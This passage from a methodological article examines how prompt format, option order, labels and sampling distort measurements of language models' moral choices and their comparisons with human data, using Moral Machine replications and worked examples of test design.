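The 70% average summarizes the model's preference well in the first case, but it matches none of the four answers in the second. The last paraphrase may have changed the meaning, or the model may be reacting to a particular word. Shi and Scherrer call this combination of high certainty and low consistency hard to interpret.

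More paraphrases help only if they vary in ways that could affect the choice. If one language model writes all of them, they may share a tone that favors one action, and a hundred paraphrases would then give a precise estimate of the choice only under that tone. Sauter and Schirmer describe their average over six question forms as invariant to the form, which overstates what averaging can do. Their main result is safer because it compares two versions of a scenario under the same six forms, so a bias that affects both versions equally largely cancels.

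Averaging across wordings is sometimes unnecessary. If a company's reporting hotline always sends a model the same prompt, employees will see each answer at the rate that prompt produces, even if a paraphrase would reverse the rates.

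## How do these artifacts distort comparisons with human choices?

Researchers often judge a model's choices by how closely they match people's. An artifact can make the two seem more or less alike than they are. In one well-documented case, involving driverless-car dilemmas, the layout of the scenarios could make a habit of answering "Case 1" look like a preference for saving more lives.

### The Moral Machine comparison

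The Moral Machine (Awad et al., 2018) was a website where people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions. In a typical scenario, the car can either continue ahead and kill three pedestrians crossing on a red signal or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. The scenarios vary nine attributes. Six describe the potential victims: number, species, age, gender, social status and fitness. The other three are whether the car swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal.

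The average marginal component effect measures how much one attribute changes the chance that a respondent spares a group, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For group size, it is

effect = share of choices that spare the larger group − share that spare the smaller group

Someone who spares the larger group 80% of the time has an effect of 0.6, and someone who chooses at random has an effect of 0. The method requires the attributes to vary independently. If the larger group were usually also the younger one, a preference for youth would look like a preference for saving more people.

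In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto gave text versions of these scenarios to four models from 2023. The prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", and the model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto then calculated each model's nine effects and its overall distance from people:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the model's effects and people's)

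GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to people's choices. But *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) reports that GPT-4's effects for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Takemoto suggested that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people, whose inclinations are milder. However, the human effect for saving humans over pets would also be 0.6 if 80% of people always spared the humans and 20% always spared the pets.

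### How "Case 1" can look like a value

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's code and found that it distributed the attributes unevenly between the two cases. Among the scenarios about group size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the victims, would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time and show an effect of 0.50, close to the human effect of 0.6.

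The same calculation for the other five attributes of the victims gives these effects, alongside approximate human values from Ahmad and Takemoto:

| Preference | Always "Case 1" | Always "Case 2" | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group over smaller | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.6 |
| Humans over pets | −0.51 | +0.51 | +0.6 |
| Young over old | −0.51 | +0.51 | +0.5 |
| High status over low | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.3 |
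| Fit over unfit | +0.49 | −0.49 | +0.2 |
| Women over men | −0.49 | +0.49 | +0.1 |

In the 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always had the same case number, so a model that always picked the same case would appear to have the strongest possible preference for one group.

When Oh and Demberg repeated the test with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, it appeared to favor larger groups, older people, higher-status people, fitter people and men. These preferences match the directions in the "Case 1" column. The one exception is the choice between humans and pets, where Takemoto had found the model nearly neutral.

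The sizes of the effects fit this explanation less well. If a model picks Case 1 in a fraction c of scenarios, regardless of their content, its effect for group size is about c − 0.5. Llama 2 picked Case 1 in 53% of its clear answers, which predicts an effect of 0.03 for group size and a similarly small one for gender. Its measured preference for men was greater than 0.1. Uneven placement can't explain a preference that large on its own, unless Llama 2 favored Case 1 in some kinds of scenarios and Case 2 in others.

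### From "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)"

Changing the labels gave stronger evidence. Oh and Demberg gave Llama 2 the same unevenly placed scenarios but labeled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)". Apart from invalid answers such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", the model almost always picked "(B)". By the arithmetic above, always picking the second option should produce the effects in the "Case 2" column, and nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences did reverse. A study that used letters would have reported that Llama 2 preferred saving fewer people.

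The wording mattered too. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) used the Moral Machine's original descriptions instead of Takemoto's. GPT-3.5 leaned toward saving fewer people, whereas Takemoto had found that it leaned toward saving more. Llama 2 refused every prompt. Vida and colleagues suspected that Takemoto's phrase "better for autonomous driving" had influenced GPT-3.5, but they didn't test this.

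### What balanced scenarios showed

Oh and Demberg then regenerated the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to appear under either case. A habit of picking one case now adds nothing to the effects. A model that decides only on the content should pick each case about half the time, so its use of the two cases also shows how much the slot matters. They tested models from 2023 and 2024:

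| Model | Picked Case 1 | Picked Case 2 | Preferences on balanced scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, trained on example answers | at most 1% | 99% | Close to zero on many attributes |
| OLMo, trained on human preferences | at most 4% | 96% | Close to zero on many attributes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 53% | Clearer on several attributes |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 49% | Clearer on several attributes |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 59% | Clearer on several attributes |

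Many of the three larger models' preferences differed substantially from those in Takemoto's study. Oh and Demberg also report that both OLMo versions markedly preferred passengers to pedestrians, but this finding is hard to reconcile with their counts. The first version chose Case 1 in only 237 of about 25,000 such scenarios. It spared the passengers in all 237, but that would shift the effect by only about 0.02.

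GPT-4 still leaned toward Case 2, which it chose in 64% of its clear answers. This may explain why, in the original comparison, GPT-4 slightly preferred to save unfit characters (an effect of −0.1), while people somewhat preferred to save fit ones (0.2). Case 2 usually spared the unfit characters in the original scenarios, so choosing it 64% of the time would produce an effect of about −0.14. With balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg found it hard to say that the models had any preference about fitness. The explanation is tentative because it assumes that GPT-4 leaned toward Case 2 as strongly in the fitness scenarios as elsewhere.

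### How often individual answers flipped

An average effect can stay the same while many individual answers change, so Oh and Demberg also compared answers to the same balanced scenario under different prompts. They did this for four open-weight models:

| Change from the original prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
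| Case numbers trade places, outcomes stay put | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes trade places, case numbers stay put | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Average of seven changes that keep the case numbers | 48% | 20% | 34% | 16% |
| Same answer under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

If these rates count changes in the chosen outcome, Mistral's results suggest that it favored whichever outcome appeared in a particular position. Its choice rarely changed when only the case numbers moved, but usually changed when the outcomes moved. Oh and Demberg instead describe the pattern as a preference for a particular label.

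A model that guessed would change its answer only half the time. Llama 2 changed its answer 87% of the time when the prompt told it never to start its response with "I", an instruction meant to prevent refusals. This suggests that the new prompt systematically moved its answers toward a different slot.

The lower rates are harder to interpret. Some of the changes are ordinary sampling variation, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6, and the comparison includes no second run of the original prompt to show how many. Requiring the same answer under all 16 prompts is also a very strict test. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer under an average of 21% of the variations. If those changes had been spread evenly and independently over the scenarios, only about 3% of scenarios would have kept the same answer under all 16 prompts. The actual figure was 12.6%, so the model was much steadier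 on some scenarios than on others. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems too strong for Llama 3.1 70B. A model can reliably prefer to save more people and still have little preference between a fit person and an unfit one. Oh and Demberg also found that models were accurate when one outcome killed people and the other spared them, so the instability came mainly from less clear choices.

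### Does a larger model become more human?

Later studies used much the same design. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with the human effects. Each tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from the human effects by about 21%. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

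Larger models may be closer to people because they learn human preferences more accurately, but position and label pulls could produce part of the same trend. On the six attributes in the first table, a model that always picked Case 1 would be about 1.65 away from people, one that always picked Case 2 would be 1.58 away, and one with no preferences or pulls would be 1.05 away. If a pull weakens as models grow, the distance shrinks even if the models' values stay the same.

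Takemoto generated these scenarios with the 2024 method and doesn't say whether the new set corrected the uneven placement. Even balanced placement would not completely remove the problem. If a model follows its preference in half of the scenarios and picks a fixed slot in the other half, all its measured effects are halved. A weaker bias toward one slot would therefore still bring the model closer to people on attributes where people have clear preferences. Researchers could test this explanation by running each scenario in both orders and checking whether the models whose choices changed least were also the closest to people.

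### Matching a divided public by picking the first option

Balanced placement can also cause the opposite error, making a model with a strong position bias look very similar to people. A model that always picks the first option will choose to report the safety record in 50% of balanced trials, which matches an evenly divided public.

Here is the gap, in percentage points, between three invented models and three invented publics:

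| Share of people who would report | Model always picks the first option | Model always reports | Model reports 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 60% | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 0 |

On closely divided questions, the model that ignores the actions comes closer to the human shares than both models that have a preference. Suppose the human share for reporting varies evenly between 40% and 60% across many scenarios. The model that ignores the actions is off by an average of 5 points, while a model that always picks the action most people would choose is off by an average of 45.

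Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this problem in their census study of 43 models, none newer than 2024. Averaging over option orders made the answers of the models without chat training nearly uniform. The chat-trained models' answers varied more, but were still generally closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the human populations most, yet its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

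A model that splits its answers evenly appears to represent whichever group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the difference between answer distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose one group splits 55/45 on reporting and another splits 80/20. For a model that answers 50/50, the divergence is about 0.01 bits from the first group and 0.32 bits from the second. The model seems to share the first group's views, but it would be equally close to a group that split 45/55.

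The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys covering 60 US demographic groups and 60 national populations. It is a simpler explanation for earlier claims about whose views models represent. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models, which have no chat training, were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. In those surveys, these groups' answers were closest to uniform. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, had some of the least uniform answers.

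This pattern doesn't explain every apparent resemblance between models and people, because three of the larger chat models didn't follow it before the adjustment for option order. But it shows why a comparison with people needs a baseline. If a model is no closer to a group than a respondent who always answers 50/50 would be, the match is not evidence that the model shares the group's views.

### When decisive models meet ten-person samples

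Newer models often differ from a divided public for the opposite reason, because they nearly always choose the same action. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this with STAR, a test that uses advice scenarios based on psychological questionnaires. They kept 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and used a Gemini 3 model to turn each into 16 scenarios. They then kept the 2,262 scenarios that three reviewers all agreed posed a real dilemma, with two actions that expressed opposite sides of the statement.

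The models answered in their own words, and a Gemini model matched their answers to the two actions. The researchers reviewed 100 of these matches and agreed with all of them. The models' repeated answers agreed more than 90% of the time, even on scenarios where ten people had split evenly.

In scenarios where eight of the ten people agreed, even the strongest models favored the other action about 15 to 20% of the time. Smaller models matched the majority only slightly more often than chance. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All ten people preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking immediately.

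Ten people give only a rough estimate of what a population would choose. If the true share is p, the standard deviation of the share in a sample of n people is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a population is evenly divided between two choices, the share estimated from ten human answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. For a model that perfectly matches this population, the share estimated from twenty answers has a standard error of about 11 points. The model would therefore show an average gap of about 15 points in this test.

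Some of the five-to-five splits must come from populations that lean one way. If every true share were equally likely before the survey, the populations behind these splits would have an average majority of about 61%. That is far below the models' 90% agreement, so sampling error explains only part of the contrast.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain most of the models' disagreement with strong majorities. An evenly divided population puts eight or more of ten people on the same side about 11% of the time, so some apparent consensus is due to chance. But if all population shares are equally likely beforehand, the true majority would be on the other side in only about 3% of eight-to-two splits. That figure would be higher if most scenarios divided people closely. Asking 50 people about each scenario where a model opposed the majority would show how many of these disagreements are real.

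### What the instruction to commit adds

The STAR prompt limited answers to two sentences, required the model to recommend exactly one action, and told it not to avoid the question. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this necessary because most models otherwise often said that both actions were possible. People, however, could answer "About the same". They did so 7% of the time, and each such answer counted as half a vote for each action.

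This difference in format could make the models seem more decisive than they are, because a forced choice can turn indecision into an apparent preference. Leaving out the people's neutral answers didn't change the main conclusions, but that doesn't show how the models would have answered if they had also had a neutral option.

The wording of the scenario might influence which action a model chooses, even though the instruction doesn't determine it. All 20 answers were responses to the same user message, so the two actions always appeared in the same order. A model that favored the action mentioned last would look just as consistent as one with a real preference. If different models shared that tendency, they would also agree with each other. Reversing the order of the two actions in the message would test for this.

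### Do people have the same response effects?

People's answers also depend on the form of a question. Didenko and colleagues cite survey research by Schwarz and colleagues that found people tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. But Didenko and colleagues also cite Mackinnon and Wang, who argue that a preference for early options has little practical effect in self-report questionnaires.

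Models don't reliably show the same pattern as people, even though they also receive the options as text. In the census study, models favored the letter "A" even when it wasn't at the top of the list, which a preference for early options can't explain. Didenko and colleagues report that Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) found a preference for later options. In Park and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, the direction of the preference varied between questions.

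Tjuatja and colleagues compared known response effects in people with those in models from 2023 or earlier. According to a summary by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the models' effects were generally not human-like. Oh and Demberg add that typos and scrambled letters significantly changed the models' answers, while people are known to be robust to such edits. This is weak evidence about current models, but it gives good reason not to assume that an effect known from human surveys will appear in a model with the same direction and size.

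Answer words and middle options can also affect people and models differently. In Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, rewording the question changed models' yes/no answers much more than people's, and people chose the coin flip in kidney allocation far more often than models did. Adding a neutral option to both the human and model versions of a test could therefore widen or narrow the gap between the two groups, even if their preferences between the two main actions stayed the same.

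### Why both groups need the same forms

If people and models answer different questions, their answers may differ because of the questions. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models with more than 100 million votes from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*. In the standard trolley case, 73% of the players' votes were for pulling the lever, and every model pulled it.

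The players only had to vote, while the models had to play "an ethics expert", answer "without evasion", and give a detailed explanation. Some versions also told the models to follow a particular moral philosophy. Any of these instructions could change a close decision. The human group also shrank during the game, from about 15.3 million votes on the first scenario to 6.9 million on the last, and people who stayed until the end may differ from those who left.

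A better comparison would give both groups the same scenario text, question, answer options and instructions. It would also randomize the option order for people as well as for models. Suppose both groups would split 50/50 if order had no effect, but people are slightly drawn to the first option and the model is drawn to the second:

| Respondents | Share for reporting when it comes first | When it comes second | Average |
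|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Model | 35% | 65% | 50% |

If people and the model all see the reporting option first, the two groups appear to differ by 20 points. The gap is 5 points if only the model's order is randomized, and it disappears if both orders are used for both groups. A single order can also make groups with different preferences look alike if it shifts their answers in opposite directions.

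### When the same form still isn't enough

The averages in that table are equal, but order affects the model three times as much as it affects people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that survey experts carefully worded the census questions to avoid systematic biases in people, but that this wording doesn't prevent such biases in a model.

Temperature also distorts the comparison, because people have no equivalent setting. If 60% of the public would report, a model that chooses to report 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 matches the public. At a temperature of 0, the same model chooses to report every time on the same question, which puts it 40 points away from the public.

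People and models may also skip questions for different reasons. A person who skips the safety-record question may be bored or unsure, while a model may refuse because the question resembles a request for advice on misconduct. Dropping missing answers from both groups could therefore remove undecided people from the human data and a whole category of scenarios from the model data.

For these reasons, comparing how people and models respond to the same change is often safer than comparing their overall shares. If making the falsified record more dangerous raises the share choosing to report it by 20 percentage points among people and by 3 in a model, a constant pull toward one option is less likely to explain the difference, unless the model's share was already close to 100%.

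Comparisons between models may be more stable than comparisons between models and people. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same ranking across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores changed by more than 20% of the scale. If people took only one version of the test, their score would stay fixed while the models' scores changed. The same public could then appear more traditional than most of the models under one version and less traditional under another.

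## How can a test separate a preference from its format?

An experimenter can measure several artifacts at once by combining every version of one format feature with every version of the others. Suppose they write 40 scenarios like the safety-record item, each about a different case of workplace misconduct, with the same two actions: report it now or speak to the colleague first. Each scenario appears in both orders, with the letter A on either action, and in three wordings. That makes 12 forms per scenario, and the model answers each form five times:

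40 scenarios × 2 orders × 2 label assignments × 3 wordings × 5 samples = 2,400 calls

This number is reasonable for one-letter answers. Himmelreich made at least 3,200 calls to test four wordings of two dilemmas on four models, and says such testing can be done on a small budget.

### What each comparison identifies

| Comparison | Answers on each side | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting listed first or second | 1,200 | Position pull |
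| Reporting labeled A or B | 1,200 | Label pull |
| One wording or another | 800 | Effect of the wording |
| One scenario or another | 60 | How the choice depends on the case |
| Identical prompts | 1 | Noise floor |

The two sides of each format comparison match in every other respect, so a label pull can't pass for a position pull.

Crossing the features also shows whether one changes the effect of another. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found large effects of this kind in a GPT-4 version from June 2023. They showed the model three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the type of label (letters or symbols), the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the "closer" or "farther" set, and whether the model had to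 explain its answer. They used 32 prompts for each of 180 groups of sets, for a total of 5,760 calls.

GPT-4 picked the first-listed option 63% of the time overall, 54% with letter labels and 73% with symbols. With letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time. Position affected its choices more when labels affected them less, as also happened with the uncommon letters that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried. Asking for an explanation reduced the first option's share from 68% to 58%. The 92% preference for one slot mentioned earlier came from prompts that listed the letters in alphabetical order and asked for the "closer" set.

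The least biased prompts for GPT-4 weren't the least biased for Llama 3.1, so Brucks and Toubia recommend combining prompts instead of searching for a neutral one. When they took the majority answer over all 32 prompts, GPT-4 chose the set they had arbitrarily numbered 2 in 50.01% of cases. They acknowledge that a coin flip would be unbiased too, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4's answers depended on the sets' contents. In a separate experiment with single words, combining prompts also made the answers more accurate, judged by a rough independent measure of word similarity. If testing every combination of format features is impractical, they advise balancing at least order and labels.

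### Dividing up the variation

The experimenter can then ask how much of the variation in the 2,400 answers comes from the scenarios and how much from the format. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, divides measurement error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

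Count each answer for reporting as 1 and each answer for speaking first as 0. If 60% of the answers favor reporting, their total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It might divide like this:

| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.08 | The model favors reporting more when the record covers brakes than when it covers a coffee machine |
| Form | 0.01 | One wording makes reporting more common in every scenario |
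| Scenario × form | 0.05 | Reversing the order changes the choice in some scenarios but not others |
| Sampling | 0.10 | The model answers the identical prompt differently |

The five answers to each identical prompt give the sampling variance. Differences between forms beyond that variance belong to the second row if they recur in every scenario and to the third if they don't. The third row is often important because position pull mainly changes close decisions. With only one answer per prompt, the experimenter couldn't separate the last two rows. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that robustness benchmarks typically draw only one answer per prompt.

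These variances also show what more calls would buy. For the average share over these 12 forms,

variance of the average = scenario ÷ S + interaction ÷ (S × F) + sampling ÷ (S × F × R)

where S is the number of scenarios, F the number of forms and R the number of samples per prompt. The standard error is the square root of the result:

| Scenarios | Forms | Samples per prompt | Calls | Standard error |
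|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 5 | 2,400 | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 12 | 10 | 4,800 | 4.6 points |
| 80 | 12 | 5 | 4,800 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 12 | 1 | 2,400 | 2.2 points |

Doubling the samples barely helps here because the test still has only 40 independent scenarios. Replacing repeated samples with new scenarios helps much more, although writing 200 good dilemmas is a lot harder than making another 2,400 calls.

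The formula describes only the 12 forms in the test, so it leaves out the second row of the variance table. The two orders and the two ways of assigning A and B are the only ones possible, so their effects largely cancel in the average. But the three wordings are a small sample of the possible wordings. If wording accounts for half of the variance between forms, allowing for untried wordings raises the standard error from 4.6 to about 6 points. Only more wordings can reduce that added error, however many scenarios the test includes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that when the models judging a benchmark disagree about which systems are better, more questions can't make up for having too few judges.

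### How well do the forms agree?

A generalizability coefficient measures how reliably a test ranks whatever it is meant to compare. If the aim is to find out in which scenarios the model most favors reporting, the coefficient is

G = scenario ÷ [scenario + interaction ÷ F + sampling ÷ (F × R)]

It runs from 0 to 1. A form that raises reporting equally in every scenario doesn't change the ranking, so the form variance drops out. With the invented variances above:

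| Forms | Samples per prompt | Calls per scenario | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.93 |

Twelve calls spread over 12 forms rank the scenarios more reliably than 60 calls with one form. Huang found a similar imbalance in the acceptability ratings. In the median model configuration, 90% of the variation across forms came from differences between the forms and 10% from repeated sampling. The ratings were still fairly reliable, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.97 for a single form.

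A test that ranks scenarios well for one model may still rank models poorly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient for how well safety scores would rank models if the benchmarks or the scaffold (the software around the model) changed. With five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, it was only 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51.

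Nobody knows these variances before running a test, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to show where the variation comes from. The experimenter can then decide whether to use the remaining calls for more scenarios, prompts or repeats. The pilot can reveal variation only among the prompts it includes, so three nearly identical wordings would make the test look more reliable than it is.

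The published result should show the spread across forms beside the average. For the invented test, it could read: "60% for reporting (95% interval 51% to 69%); 44% to 76% across the 12 forms; same majority under every form in 12 of 40 scenarios." The interval describes uncertainty about new scenarios, while the range shows what a researcher with only one form might have reported. A specification curve goes further and plots the result for every defensible version of an analysis. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh apply this idea to prompts and calculate how much of the variation comes from choices such as framing, persona and temperature.

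### Answers that change with the date

The same prompt to the same model version can produce different results on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to Himmelreich's original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 answers on 14 March. The drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the rates were stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. He hadn't recorded the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it.

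In Huang's supplement, one measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's order effect without reasoning shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 between June and August 2026, while its yes/no bias on the same prompts stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing the two veterinary dilemmas. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights and configuration behind a model name don't change, but the surrounding software can cause minor differences. The order result comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a researcher who tracked only the yes/no bias would have missed these changes.

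Some models drift less. When Huang repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer about 98% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna did so 86% of the time over 3 to 14 days, but its answers also vary more from one sample to the next.

In the 2,400-call test, the experimenter could collect one sample of every prompt on each of five days, which takes 480 calls a day. A change in the model would then affect every form equally and would show up in the daily averages. If the test takes months, repeating a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end serves the same purpose.

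For every answer, the experimenter should log the date and time, the model version, the system fingerprint if there is one, the temperature, and both the requested and the actual amount of reasoning. They should also save the raw reply and the complete request, which can contain more than the experimenter wrote. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line tool by default added a software-engineering prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools.

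### Do the choices form a ranking?

The model's choices could be the same under all 12 forms and on all five days and still contradict one another. Suppose the safety-record item had a third action, asking the safety office to recheck everyone's records. The model might consistently choose reporting over speaking first, speaking first over the recheck, and the recheck over reporting. No ranking of the three actions can produce those choices. They violate transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers the first action to the second and the second to the third also prefer the first to the third.

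Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity with seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. They paired one-sentence violations of these principles, such as a student copying a classmate's answers and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and asked which was morally worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. They used six sets of violations, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gave 60 groups of 21 choices, which they tested in three ways:

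| Requirement | Groups that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the favored answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking does so, and each favored answer has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The first result is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. But a ranking can also come from the format. If the pairs list the principles in a consistent order, a model that always picks the first situation produces a perfect ranking, and reversing the order reverses the ranking. In one set of violations, reversing the order moved physical harm from worst to second-least bad in Grok's ranking. Across the five models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the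 most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual groups, which Wasson and colleagues call an aggregation artifact.

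This is a good reason to check individual scenarios before interpreting an average, but it isn't an argument against counterbalancing. Their average combined different violations as well as different orders. Averaging only the two orders within each set would have reduced position pull without mixing the violations, but they don't report that. They also read first-token probabilities with reasoning turned off, so the models might be more coherent when they reason and answer in text.

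The 40 scenarios can't test transitivity as they stand, because each offers only one pair of actions. Adding a third action to ten of them creates 20 more pairs and requires another 1,200 calls. A model that chose at random would be transitive in three out of four scenarios on average, so passing once is weak evidence, but it would pass all ten only about 6% of the time.

### Does agreement across forms reveal a disposition?

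Researchers disagree about what passing these checks would show about a model. Huang argues that agreement across separate conversations must come from a stable underlying disposition, because the model can't coordinate its answers between them. Himmelreich treats such a disposition as a hypothesis that agreement supports. He says models might instead construct their answers in context, with different prompts activating different modes of reasoning, and that his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

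Huang's "must" seems too strong, because the unchanged story text or a standard answer learned in training could also push every answer the same way.

A model with a stable disposition should make the same choice when a question is reworded or asked in a longer conversation, unless it is close to undecided. Its choices about related cases should also be consistent with each other. If models instead construct their answers in context, their choices should agree most across similar prompts and less as the setting changes, even when the facts of the case stay the same.

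Some existing results suggest that models have stable dispositions, and others suggest that they construct their preferences in context. In Himmelreich's wording tests, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the person off the footbridge, which fits a stable disposition, but its answers about the lever depended heavily on the wording, which looks more like construction. The order effects that Wasson and colleagues found also favor construction, at least for models that aren't reasoning. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with questions about opposite actions, GPT-5.6-Luna's stances across the dilemmas still correlated at 0.82 with its earlier ones, which favors a disposition. Perhaps only some of a model's choices are stable, in which case researchers need to settle the question separately for each kind of scenario.

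Predicting answers in advance is a harder test than explaining them afterward. Huang tried this with the yes/no biases of Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing predictions for ten new dilemmas before decoding any of the answers. The predicted average pull toward "no" was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of only 0.20. An experimenter could test a supposed preference similarly by predicting which action the model will choose in new scenarios and under new wordings.

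### What to report

Himmelreich recommends pre-registration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, because a researcher could otherwise try several prompts and report only the one with the most convenient result. (He notes that he didn't pre-register his own study.) A report on a scenario test should include:

- the pre-registered plan, with the forms, the main comparison and the rule for scoring non-answers
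- the full text of every scenario and form
- the number of scenarios, separately from the number of calls, with intervals based on resampling scenarios
- the average choice share, the share under each form, and how many scenarios changed their majority choice
- the noise floor
- the rates of refusals, hedged answers and unreadable answers, for each scenario and form
- the collection dates, model version and settings, and the results of any repeated prompts
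- the raw answers, and the judge's prompt and checks if a second model classified them
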